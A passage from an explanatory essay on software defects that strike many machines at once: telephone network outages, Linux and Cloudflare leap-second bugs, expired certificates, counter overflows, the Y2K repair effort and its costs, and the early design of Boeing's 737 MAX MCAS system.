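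The trouble spread by messages within each company's network, but between the companies it was a replicated failure, and people had time to act. Los Angeles had a first outage on 10 June, 16 days before the large ones. But key staff at Bell Atlantic apparently never heard about it, according to a federal investigation described in the Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms’ Failure to Share Information*. The investigators concluded that the companies could have avoided or reduced the later outages by sharing what they knew.

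### When recovery spreads the failure

In all three cases, the damaging messages came from routines meant to keep the network working: a return to service at AT&T, a repeated update on the ARPANET and a warning at DSC. Such routines can easily spread a failure because they send messages to many other machines, often when something has already gone wrong, and some run so rarely that ordinary service hardly tests them.

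Network engineers call part of this problem a "poison message". *Using neural networks to identify control and management plane poison messages* (Du, Shayman and Skoog, 2003) defines this as a control message that activates a bug in the machines receiving it. If the machines keep passing it on, and each is likely enough to fail, the whole network can become unstable. Du, Shayman and Skoog (2008) contrast this spreading failure with an ordinary breakdown, in which a switch fails and its neighbours only become congested.

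AT&T's collapse fits this description only loosely. Every call message was valid, and the damage came from the timing of two of them, so a filter for bad messages would have found none. AT&T's engineers had to reduce all the traffic instead. In the ARPANET failure, engineers could single out the harmful updates because they all carried the same machine's number.

Recovery routines are still useful, since most pauses like New York's go unnoticed. But they seem to contain hardware faults better than software faults. GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a survey by the auditors of the US Congress, covered 1,006 sizeable telephone outages in 1990 and 1991. Hardware problems caused 273 of them and affected 8 million customers, while software problems caused 198 and affected 37 million. A single outage in 1990 accounted for 21.7 million of those 37 million, but even without it the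 average software outage affected more than twice as many customers as the average hardware outage. The survey does not show how many of these failures spread from machine to machine.

AT&T had another failure of this kind in April 1998, on a network that carried data for banks and credit card centres. According to *Frame relay outage causes disruption in AT&T network*, technicians were upgrading a switch that had no customers connected to it. The upgrade triggered a flaw that made the switch flood the others with false signals, and the software that monitored the network did not recognise the flood. Customers lost service for 6 to 26 hours.

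## Clocks, counters and expiry dates that stop whole fleets

Each machine's own clock can trigger a defect in the way software handles time, so the trigger reaches even a machine that has had no update for years and exchanges no messages with other copies. Nobody can withdraw this trigger the way CrowdStrike withdrew its file. A canary, the small first group of copies that engineers watch for trouble, gives no warning because it reaches the date at the same time as the rest.

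People can test for these defects by setting one computer's clock forward to see what the whole fleet will do later. But someone first has to suspect that a particular date matters, and many of the dates that have caused trouble meant something only to a small group of specialists.

### The sixty-first second

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the official world time, comes from atomic clocks, which run more evenly than the Earth turns. Since 1972 timekeepers have added a leap second to UTC whenever the gap between it and time measured by the Earth's rotation approached 0.9 seconds. They have done this 27 times, most recently on 31 December 2016, according to International Business Times' *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds*. The Earth's rotation is irregular, so they cannot set the dates far ahead. Boursorama's *La petite seconde en plus, c'est fini !* puts the notice at less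 than six months.

A clock that follows the rule shows 23:59:60 before 00:00:00. Most computers can't do this because they count the seconds since the start of 1970 and treat every day as exactly 86,400 seconds long. That leaves no number for the extra second, so they usually repeat one instead. In 2012, the blog Some Bits reported that two Ubuntu machines had run 23:59:59 twice, while a Mac had already reached 00:00:00 when it jumped back. If a program times an event by subtracting one clock reading from another, an event during the repeated second can appear to end before it began.

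Leap seconds are not quite a pure clock trigger, because a computer needs advance notice of them. The Linux kernel inserts a leap second only if another program, normally the one that synchronizes the clock with network time servers, has set a flag beforehand. A machine that doesn't get the notice runs a second fast until that program corrects the clock. The machines that do get it still all insert the leap second at the same instant.

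### Linux, 30 June 2012

One part of the Linux kernel keeps the time of day, and another runs the high-resolution timers that wake programs at requested times. The timers use a stored offset to convert a steady internal count into the time of day. When someone sets the clock, the kernel calls the function `clock_was_set` to update the timers' offset.

Stultz (2012) found in *Potential fix for leapsecond caused futex issue (v2)* that the kernel did not call this function at a leap second. The kernel moved its clock back by one second, but the timers kept the old offset and so were one second ahead.

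This hardly mattered for long waits. If a program at 00:00:10 was set to wake at 00:00:15, the timers already read 00:00:11, so it woke after four seconds instead of five. But a half-second wait, due to end at 00:00:10.5, ended immediately because the timers had already passed that time. Many programs run a loop in which they wait briefly for work to arrive, check whether it has, and wait again. Without the pauses, these loops ran as fast as the processor allowed. When Stultz submitted his fix, he noted that the MySQL database, the Firefox browser and software written in Java were among the programs commonly affected.

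Nothing in the kernel corrected the offset afterwards, so the overload could last indefinitely. Setting the clock to the time it already showed helped because it made the kernel call `clock_was_set`. The timers then caught up, and short waits stopped ending immediately.

The kernel had once made that call at every leap second. In the same discussion, Ceuleers (2012) pointed to a July 2007 change that removed the call because it could lock up the machine. According to the note accompanying the change, the worst that might happen was that a timer would go off a second late if timekeepers ever removed a second, and it would "never fire too early", but in 2012 timers fired a second too early. Stultz thought the defect had probably been there since that change, which would mean it stayed latent for five years, through an earlier leap second at the end of 2008. The 2008 leap second had caused a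 different Linux failure. Some Bits describes a logging bug that crashed kernels, and *Leaping seconds and looping servers* (Hutchings, 2012) lists a since-fixed fault at midnight in the kernel code that prints messages.

Stultz reproduced the 2012 failure within a day. His test program set a computer's clock to ten seconds before midnight, set the leap-second flag, and then repeatedly paused for half a second and printed a line. On a faulty machine, the lines appeared much faster as soon as the leap second passed. He got this result on three versions of the kernel. Anyone could have run the same test in the years before, which suggests that the hard part was thinking of it. In *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second*, Strowes writes that leap seconds trigger poorly tested code and expose new bugs every time.

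Some people reported a worse failure, in which the machine froze at or just before the leap second and could not accept the command that fixed the other machines. Stultz could not reproduce this at first, but by mid-July he had a second set of patches, *3.0-stable* (2012), that dealt with both the timers and a deadlock, in which two parts of a program each wait for the other. The leap second had therefore triggered at least two separate defects in the same kernel.

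Midnight UTC was ten o'clock on Sunday morning in Sydney. iTnews' *Qantas outage pinpointed on leap second Linux bug* reported chaos at the airline's check-in desks across Australia. Qantas used Altéa, a check-in system run by the travel technology company Amadeus, which confirmed that the Linux bug had caused the outage. Virgin Australia also had trouble. Hundreds of airlines used Altéa, which was down for less than an hour, according to PhocusWire. The airlines were exposed because they relied on the same supplier, but Amadeus itself failed because of a defect it shared with unrelated companies. Reddit and Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, also went down, according to Discover Magazine's *Timekeepers Ditch Leap Second Over Concerns of Digital Chaos*, and *World timekeepers approve leap hour to reduce risks to computer systems* (2026) adds LinkedIn.

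### A negative number at Cloudflare

Developers had repaired the Linux timers long before the leap second at the end of 2016, but applications could still misread a clock that went backwards. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had written its own software for DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. When this software had to pass a question to one of several internal servers, it favoured those that had been answering fastest.

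Cloudflare's DNS software timed lookups by comparing two clock readings. Its programmers had assumed that the difference could be zero but never negative. At midnight UTC on 1 January 2017, a leap second made some lookups appear to take negative time. The software averaged these results with others, and some of the averages were also negative. When the part that chose a server received a negative number, it stopped with an error. The Register's *How the NYE leap second tripped up Cloudflare* (2017) reports that the repair changed one character. The fix was in place by 06:45 UTC, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Leap Second Causes Brief Hiccup for CloudFlare DNS* (2017).

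Graham-Cumming, in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, estimates that only about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare failed at the peak, and that the problem affected only a few machines in its 102 data centres. Every machine went through the leap second, but a machine failed only if it had a lookup under way at the wrong moment and the timing error was large enough to pull the average below zero. Cloudflare's software also caught the resulting error each time, so it lost individual answers but kept running. A clock event can reach every copy of a program and still cause few failures if the defect depends on what each copy is doing at that moment.

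Some companies avoid the sudden step by smearing the leap second, which means spreading it over many hours. Spreading it over a day makes each second about 11.6 microseconds longer (1 ÷ 86,400 of a second). The clock never shows 23:59:60 and never goes back, so the rarely used leap-second code does not run. Google took this approach early. In 2012 a writer at Some Bits, whose backup program had got stuck in the Linux failure, thought Google's idea of having its time servers deliberately give the wrong time seemed cleverer than before.

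Smearing works well inside one company, but companies do it differently. If one provider centres a day-long smear on midnight and another inserts the whole second at once, their clocks differ by about half a second around midnight, which is enough to put records from the two systems in the wrong order. In its *Draft Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures (28th meeting)* (2026), the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which produces UTC, lists these inconsistencies among its reasons for ending leap seconds.

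### The vote to end leap seconds

Governments agreed at the 2022 General Conference on Weights and Measures to let UTC drift further from the Earth's rotation. BIPM's *Resolution 4* set a deadline of 2035 for the change. The date was partly a concession to Russia, whose GLONASS navigation satellites, unlike American GPS satellites, follow leap seconds, according to The Seattle Times' *It's official*.

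On 15 October 2026 the conference brought the change forward by eight years. From 20 May 2027, timekeepers will not adjust UTC until it differs from the Earth's rotation by a full hour, which will take many centuries. Britain and Russia opposed the proposal.

The urgency came from the prospect of a negative leap second. The Earth has been turning slightly faster in recent years, and if this continued, timekeepers would have to remove a second for the first time, so clocks would go from 23:59:58 straight to 00:00:00. Experts at a workshop in March 2025 put the chance of needing a negative leap second by 2035 at 30%. Douglas Arnold, who chairs the group behind an international standard for synchronising clocks over networks, told the conference that many devices had mishandled one in simulations.

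According to *Fix leapsecond triggered load spike issue* (2012), a later version of the repair, the old Linux defect would have made timers go off a second late after a negative leap second. A half-second wait would have taken a second and a half, so programs would have slowed down instead of overloading the processor. Stultz's repair covered both positive and negative leap seconds. There have been 27 positive leap seconds to expose mistakes in other software while it was in use, but no negative ones.

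The draft resolution estimates that industries relying on synchronised time would have had to spend about as much on preparing for a negative leap second as they spent on the millennium bug. It does not explain this estimate, and the bureau was arguing for the change, so the comparison deserves some caution. The case for acting does not depend on the estimate, because abolishing the trigger protects every machine with such a defect, including those whose owners don't know they have one.

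The vote could expose a different assumption, that UTC stays within 0.9 seconds of the Earth's rotation. This has held for half a century, and some programs that point telescopes or track satellites may have the limit built in. As the gap grows, such programs will start to give wrong results at about the same time. They are far fewer than the machines that run on UTC, and their owners tend to know a good deal about time. Some equipment will still be slow to change, and radio stations that broadcast the size of the gap have until 2035 to adapt to larger values, or until 2040 if they cannot replace old equipment sooner.

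### Certificates that run out

Software companies also set expiry dates of their own. A certificate is a small signed file that one machine uses to prove its identity to another, and it contains a date after which other machines should reject it. This stops a stolen or outdated certificate from working forever. But if every copy of a program comes with the same certificate, every copy loses its proof of identity in the same second unless someone has replaced it. The copies fail together because their supplier forgot to renew the file they share, even though the program that rejects it is working correctly.

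In December 2018, O2's customers in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day. Ericsson, which supplied equipment for the core of O2's network, traced the failure to an expired certificate in certain versions of its software. SoftBank, a Japanese operator that also used the software, lost service on the same day. Unlike the American telephone companies in 1991, O2 and SoftBank had no time to warn each other.

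In March 2025, phones suddenly started rejecting second-generation Chromecasts as untrustworthy. A Chromecast is a small Google device that plays video from a phone on a television, and this model was about ten years old. Each device had its own certificate, but all of these depended on a certificate that Google had used to vouch for the whole model, which had expired. Google repaired the devices with an update over the following days. Some owners had already reset their devices to factory settings, and they could not set them up again until Google had fixed the problem.

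Expired certificates ought to be the easiest of these failures to prevent, since anyone with access to the file can read the expiry date. But a company may have thousands of certificates, some inside products it no longer sells, and the engineer who installed a ten-year certificate may well have left before it expires. A company can limit the damage by giving different groups of machines certificates that expire on different days. This works only if the certificates further up the chain also expire on different days, and Google's shared a single expiry date at that level.

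### Counters that run out of numbers

Other deadlines are unwritten and follow from how computers store numbers. A program gives each number a fixed amount of space. A signed 32-bit counter, which can hold negative as well as positive values, goes up to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the program adds one more, the counter typically jumps to −2,147,483,648. After this overflow, a program that subtracts an earlier reading from a later one can get a nonsensical answer, much as Cloudflare's did.

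How long a counter takes to overflow depends on the unit of time it counts. If it counts hundredths of a second, it overflows after 2,147,483,648 ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 = 248.6 days.

In 2015 the American aviation regulator warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous operation. A software counter in the generator control units, the computers that regulate the aircraft's generators, would overflow, and the units would go into a protective mode and stop supplying power. The regulator did not say what the counter measured, but a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second would overflow after about 248.6 days.

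Airlines switch their aircraft on at different times, so this defect would not have stopped all 787s on the same day, but it was much more dangerous within a single aircraft. Each 787 has four main control units so that the others can keep working if one fails. If a mechanic had switched on all four at the same time, they would have reached the limit at the same time, possibly in flight. The immediate remedy was to turn the power off and on at regular intervals, which reset the counters to zero.

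A counter that starts from a fixed date has the same value in every machine, and a restart does not change it. The table gives two examples of each kind of counter.

| What the program counts | Space for the number | Starts from | Runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandths of a second | 32 bits, no negative values | The moment the machine starts | 49.7 days |
| Hundredths of a second | 32 bits, signed | The moment the machine starts | 248.6 days |
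| GPS weeks | 10 bits, no negative values | 6 January 1980 | 1,024 weeks, or 19.6 years; next on 21 November 2038 |
| Seconds in 32-bit Unix time | 32 bits, signed | 1 January 1970 | 68 years, on 19 January 2038 |

GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number, and the original signal has ten bits for it. After week 1,023 the number returns to 0, as it did in August 1999 and April 2019. A receiver that doesn't correct for this then gives a date almost twenty years in the past. It may still find its position correctly, but a computer that relies on it for the date will get the wrong one.

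Manufacturers often postpone this problem by choosing an earliest possible date. If a receiver's software rules out anything before January 2010, for example, it can interpret every week number correctly until August 2029, 1,024 weeks later. Then its date jumps back to 2010. The new deadline applies only to receivers with that software and appears in no public calendar, so all the receivers of one model can fail on a day when nothing unusual happens in GPS itself. Newer GPS signals use 13 bits for the week, enough for 157 years, but older receivers cannot read them.

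The limit in January 2038 affects far more kinds of software. Unix and Linux count time in seconds from the start of 1970, and many programs store this count as a signed 32-bit number. The last second that fits is 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, a program that still uses this format will typically read the date as 13 December 1901. People have known the date of this limit for decades, as they had with the year 2000 problem.

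Storing the time in 64 bits fixes the problem for about 292 billion years, and current operating systems mostly do this. But a database or file format may still store dates in 32 bits, and two programs that exchange dates have to change together. Small computers inside industrial machinery and buildings are harder still to fix, because they can stay in use for decades and their owners may have no way to update them.

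Some programs reach the limit early because they calculate with future dates. A program that used this count to work out the last payment on a 30-year loan would have failed in January 2008. These early failures help engineers because they affect a few programs at a time and leave years to look for the same mistake elsewhere. A program that only reads the current time will show no sign of the problem until 2038.

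## Y2K, a known shared flaw repaired before its date

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, also came from the way programs stored dates. Many programs kept only the last two digits of a year, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900, but people spent much of the 1990s repairing them. Few important systems failed when the date came. People still disagree about how much of that was due to the repairs.

Programmers all over the world had independently left the century out of dates, so the affected programs had the same flaw without sharing code. No supplier could send everyone a single correction, and owners had to find and repair the fault program by program. They also couldn't rely on spares. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), by the leader of the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, quotes a warning from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a United Nations body, that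 backup controllers in factories would fail along with the main ones.

### Two digits for the year

In the 1960s companies often kept their data on punched cards with 80 columns, and computer storage was very expensive. Leaving the "19" out of the year saved two characters in every date. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written programs that did this and had been proud of the space he saved. It had never occurred to him that anyone would use them for more than a few years.

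Many early databases copied the card format, according to an oral history from Columbia Engineering, so two-digit years remained after the cards had gone. Programmers expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their software, as the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Neumann (2020) recalls in *Y2K Redux* that the developers of Multics, an early operating system, noticed as early as 1965 that the business programming language COBOL had a Y2K problem.

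A program that stores years as two digits goes wrong when it compares a date before 2000 with a later one. In 2000, a child born in 1995 should be 2000 − 1995 = 5 years old, but the program calculates 00 − 95 = −95. If it ignores the minus sign, it gives the age as 95. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera calculated this age for a child and denied the parents a family subsidy. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for supposedly renting a film for a hundred years, which works out at $2.50 a day for 36,500 days.

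Sorting and expiry checks on two-digit years fail because 00 is smaller than 99. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because 99 looked more recent than 00. In 1997, a shop's card reader could reject a new card valid until 2000 because 00 comes before 97. About 10% of the machines that accepted Visa cards could not handle expiry dates after 1999, and for a time Visa asked its member banks not to issue cards that expired in 2000.

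Repair teams also had to look for related faults. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Others knew that century years are not normally leap years but forgot that every fourth one is, so their programs left out 29 February 2000. The clocks in some personal computers went back to 1980 when the century changed.

These failures came at different times. A program that handled future dates could fail before 2000, while one that produced quarterly reports might not fail until spring. In Britain, Racal's card machines began rejecting valid cards in late December 1999 because they checked dates four working days ahead. Even faults triggered at midnight on 31 December usually followed the local clock, so they reached New Zealand 18 hours before New York.

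A warning can be useful even if it comes only a few hours ahead. On 31 December 1996, day 366 of a leap year, the control system at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366. It could not handle a result of zero and shut down, which damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about this before their own copy of the system failed, and overrode it by hand.

### Finding and changing the dates

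GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a guide for US government agencies, divided the work into awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. Assessment meant listing every program and device that might use a date, which proved difficult. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms, and the US Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had. Thomas spoke to 60 IT directors from one large British group, and none was sure they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had often kept the latest version of a program in their own folders, without documenting it, and then left.

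The cleanest way to repair a two-digit year was to expand it to four digits. This removed the ambiguity permanently, but a team had to change its programs and stored data together, and coordinate with every company that exchanged dates with it.

Windowing, which was cheaper, left the two digits in the data and added a rule for reading them, for example that 00 to 19 mean 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 mean 1920 to 1999. A programmer could easily miss a place that needed the rule. Two connected systems also had to use the same window, or one might read 25 as 2025 and the other as 1925. The rule eventually stopped working, because dates passed the end of the window. In this example, 2020 would be read as 1920. Another method was to set a system's clock back 28 years, because the calendar repeats after 28 years, and to correct the dates on the way in and out.

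Many companies replaced their old systems altogether, often on the advice of suppliers and consultants, who made more profit from replacements. Most companies couldn't resist adding new features, so the projects ran late, and some cut their testing short to meet the deadline.

The basic test was to set the clock forward. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system shut down, so nobody could get in or out. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility tried 1 January 2000 on its reactor's computers, which could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, and only three of those had faults. But Kraft would have had to stop any production line that it could not monitor, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked.

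Two repaired programs could still misread each other's dates, so testing each one alone was not enough. According to a summary on the IT Law Wiki, a second GAO guide, from 1998, recommended testing each unit first, then the units together, then the whole system, and finally the chain of systems from end to end.

Much of the urgency came from outside the IT departments. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they could not approve the accounts without proof that critical systems would keep working. Visa began charging banks every month until their systems could handle the new dates. The American securities regulator took action against brokers who failed to report how ready they were. Congress limited companies' liability for good-faith disclosures about Y2K to encourage them to share what they had found.

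GAO's *Y2K Computing Challenge* (October 1999) set out how agencies should plan and rehearse for the days around the new year. Many organisations put extra staff on duty for New Year's Eve or prepared to work by hand. The US emergency management agency had about 800 people at work that night.

### What the repair cost

There was no agreed way to count the cost. According to the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), many organisations based their estimates on the number of lines of code they had to check, repair and test, and a common estimate was one dollar per line.

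The White House budget office put the federal government's share of the cost at $8.34 billion. For American government and business together, the Commerce Department estimated about $100 billion and the research company Gartner estimated $150 to $225 billion. Another research company, International Data Corporation, estimated $134 billion for the United States and $320 billion for the world. A Newsweek journalist gave the highest world figure, $500 billion. The committee lists these totals without explaining how any of them were calculated. Thomas gives a range of $300 to $500 billion for the world but says the evidence for it is poor.

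The dollar-per-line estimate was probably too high for late repairs. Forecasters in 1996 expected the price to rise from one or two dollars a line to more than four as programmers became scarce. Instead, the price fell to a few cents a line because automated tools became very good at finding and changing dates. Some of the spending went on new computers and software that companies would have bought later anyway.

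### What failed in 2000

The most serious documented failure was in PathLAN, a program that nine British hospitals used to help estimate a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The risk depends on the woman's age, which the program calculated incorrectly from January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The program gave no sign that anything was wrong, and the error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

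Other failures were more visible and mostly brief. Low-level wind-shear alarms at several American airports displayed an error message, and technicians restarted them all within a little over two hours. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. At some shops that had not installed a free update, payment software charged customers repeatedly for the same purchase. On the Navajo reservation, seven of the eight police dispatch servers failed, and officers used a manual process until 19 January.

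The repairs themselves caused some of the trouble. A faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process any data from its intelligence satellites for two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards it received only a small amount. An Australian utility that had hastily replaced its system could no longer issue accurate bills and ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

Lists of Y2K failures may be unreliable. The Senate committee could not verify every incident on its list or confirm that Y2K caused each one. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The committee's list includes none in those countries, only faults in monitoring and other secondary systems and a 45% drop in output at a Ukrainian plant.

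Some failures probably also went unreported. Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described incidents there. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

### Windows that ran out in 2020

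A program that reads only 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 reads 20 as 1920, so it could fail on 1 January 2020 much as an unrepaired program would have in 2000. Leprince-Ringuet (2020), in *The Y2K bug is back, causing headaches for developers again*, reported a series of incidents that seemed to come from this shortcut. The security company Sophos, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, explained how such failures could happen but treated the reports as allegations.

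Windowing may not have caused the best-known failure, in which New York City's 14,000 parking meters stopped accepting cards at the start of 2020. The city's transport department said that the payment software had an end date of 1 January 2020, which the manufacturer, Parkeon, had never changed (NY1, 2020). Parkeon said that an anti-fraud setting had disabled card payments after that date (NBC New York, 2020). Neither cited a two-digit year as the cause.

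The meters did fail as a fleet, and others with the same software had similar trouble in other cities. Crews in New York had to reconfigure the meters one at a time. They had repaired just over 1,750 by 3 January, according to the New York City Department of Transportation's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020). They finished on 7 January. Meanwhile, drivers could pay with coins or a phone app.

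Thomas points out that nobody knows how many systems still use a date window that will run out. Programmers chose different cutoff years, so the resulting failures should be spread over decades, unlike those of 2000.

### Was the money well spent?

The economist Quiggin (2005) makes the main sceptical case in *The Y2K scare*. He accepts that the flaw was real and that repairs prevented some minor problems, but argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A semi-official British group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year, yet neither country had serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had ignored the problem reopened in January with few difficulties.

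Quiggin thinks most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", repairing programs only after they went wrong, except for a few critical systems that have to run continuously. In his view, managers repaired too much to avoid blame. A manager who overspent could credit the repairs for the quiet new year, while one who did nothing and then had a failure risked a lawsuit, especially in the United States.

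He also argues that the evidence by mid-1999 gave no reason to expect critical failures in 2000. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and Gartner expected 35% of the failures to come during 1999, yet no critical system had failed. This argument is less convincing, because most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by the end of 1998. Those repairs, which he considered unnecessary, could have prevented critical failures in 1999.

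Defenders of the spending point to faults that testing found. Besides the Swedish reactor, Thomas cites Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile, which would not have fired, and an error on BP's oil platforms that BP said justified its whole programme. These faults were serious, but Quiggin might well have tested such systems too. The disagreement is about the thousands of errors in ordinary billing, payroll and stock programs.

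The defenders attribute Italy's good luck partly to help from abroad. Countries that started late could use others' tools and experience, and multinational companies repaired their foreign branches and pushed local suppliers to do the same. The Senate committee also thought observers had underestimated how much work was done in the last two months of 1999. Some organisations set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

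Quiggin replies that if borrowing other people's repairs worked so well, Australia should have done it too. That is a fair point for any single country, but somebody had to develop the tools first. He also rejects the suggestion that Italy had too few computers to be at risk, arguing that countries with older machines should, if anything, have suffered more.

Italy spent a considerable amount on Y2K. Thomas quotes figures for 1999 that come to about $195 per telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy, using telephone lines as a rough proxy for the number of computers. But Americans had started earlier. IDC's total of $134 billion for the United States is about $780 per line, so if Italy spent little before 1999, the overall gap was closer to eight to one. Italy is therefore good evidence that a much cheaper programme could work, but it doesn't show that a country could safely do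 nothing.

The evidence on embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery and buildings, favours Quiggin. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. After tests in late 1999, the forecast fell to 0.001%. Thomas himself says that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and that some suppliers made customers replace equipment that had never contained a clock.

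PathLAN is harder for Quiggin to explain. Fix on failure works only if someone notices the failure, and the hospitals' program kept producing plausible results. His exception for critical systems might not have covered the program, because it did not have to run continuously like an aircraft's navigation system. Fix on failure also requires enough programmers to make the repairs. Programmers were already scarce in the late 1990s, and would have been scarcer if thousands of companies had needed them in the same week.

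Better evidence could have settled much of this. Engineers could have run a random sample of unrepaired programs on isolated computers with the clock set forward, and recorded how many failed, how badly, and how long the errors would have gone unnoticed. Researchers could also have compared similar companies that repaired early, late or not at all, counting the failures they kept quiet. Quiggin would be right if nearly all the programs had failed in obvious ways that took an hour to fix, but the large programmes would look much more sensible if many had silently produced wrong results.

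Neither Australia nor the United States seriously evaluated its programme afterwards. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that almost no peer-reviewed research existed and that hardly anyone had changed their mind. He is probably right that most embedded chips and small businesses' systems could have been fixed after they failed, but this was a poor plan for programs whose mistakes could hurt people before anyone saw them.

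### Why prevention was possible

Owners could remove this flaw before it did harm because, unlike with most software defects, they knew what was wrong and when it would matter. They could search for it even in programs that had worked perfectly for decades. The Australian Treasury observed that, unlike most economic disturbances, the timing of Y2K was "known precisely", according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. This gave companies time to make repairs and to arrange other ways of working.

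Anyone who could set a computer's clock could run the basic test. Owners could usually change the code themselves, get a new version from the supplier, or replace the system. If they had lost the source code or the fault was inside a chip, they often had to replace the system.

CrowdStrike and the Linux developers could have found their defects with equally simple tests, but they did not know to look. Y2K was unusual because the people responsible knew about the defect in time to act. It is very uncertain whether the makers of AI models will learn of their models' defects in time.

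Even with this knowledge, most organisations did not act early. The developers of Multics had recognised the problem in 1965, but in a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, only 8% had carried out a full audit of their systems. Organisations did most of the work in the last few years before 2000, after auditors, regulators and large customers began asking for proof.

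## One design flaw, separate crashes: MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing engineers asked about the weaknesses of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, more than two years before the first crash. Unlike the year 2000 problem, these weaknesses had no known date that forced anyone to resolve them. The aircraft entered service in May 2017. False sensor readings set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

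Much of the evidence about MCAS comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, harshly criticizes both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that certified the aircraft. But it quotes so many internal Boeing emails that readers can judge most of the decisions for themselves.

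### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. The 737 sits too low to the ground for the new engines to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward.

This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The rules require the resistance pilots feel when they pull back on the control column to change smoothly, but in one test manoeuvre, a tight high-speed turn, it slackened. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When the angle of attack was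 too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and never compared them. These sensors stick out into the airflow, and the FAA knew they sometimes failed. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases on American aircraft since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other equipment damaged the sensors.

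### A larger push, repeated

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly. It acted only if both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. A slow approach to a stall produces little extra G-force, so the new version could not require high G-force before acting. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could now cause a much larger movement of the stabiliser.

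MCAS could also act repeatedly. Pilots could stop it and bring the nose back up with the electric trim switches, which move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again, by up to another 2.5 degrees. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

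Boeing had built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker. This version used at least two sensors, had less power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column, which did not work on the 737 MAX.

Boeing had completed its analysis of single and multiple failures before it expanded MCAS, and did not repeat the analysis afterwards. It had identified a false angle-of-attack reading as a possible failure but relied on engineering judgment instead of analysing it. When Boeing and the FAA separately reviewed this work after the first crash, neither found any breach of the regulations.

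### Questions inside Boeing

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked by email whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS undoing his trim corrections, the same engineer asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer wrote that he did not think the repeated activation was a safety problem, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Those at a meeting on 22 June concluded that no redesign was needed. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one.

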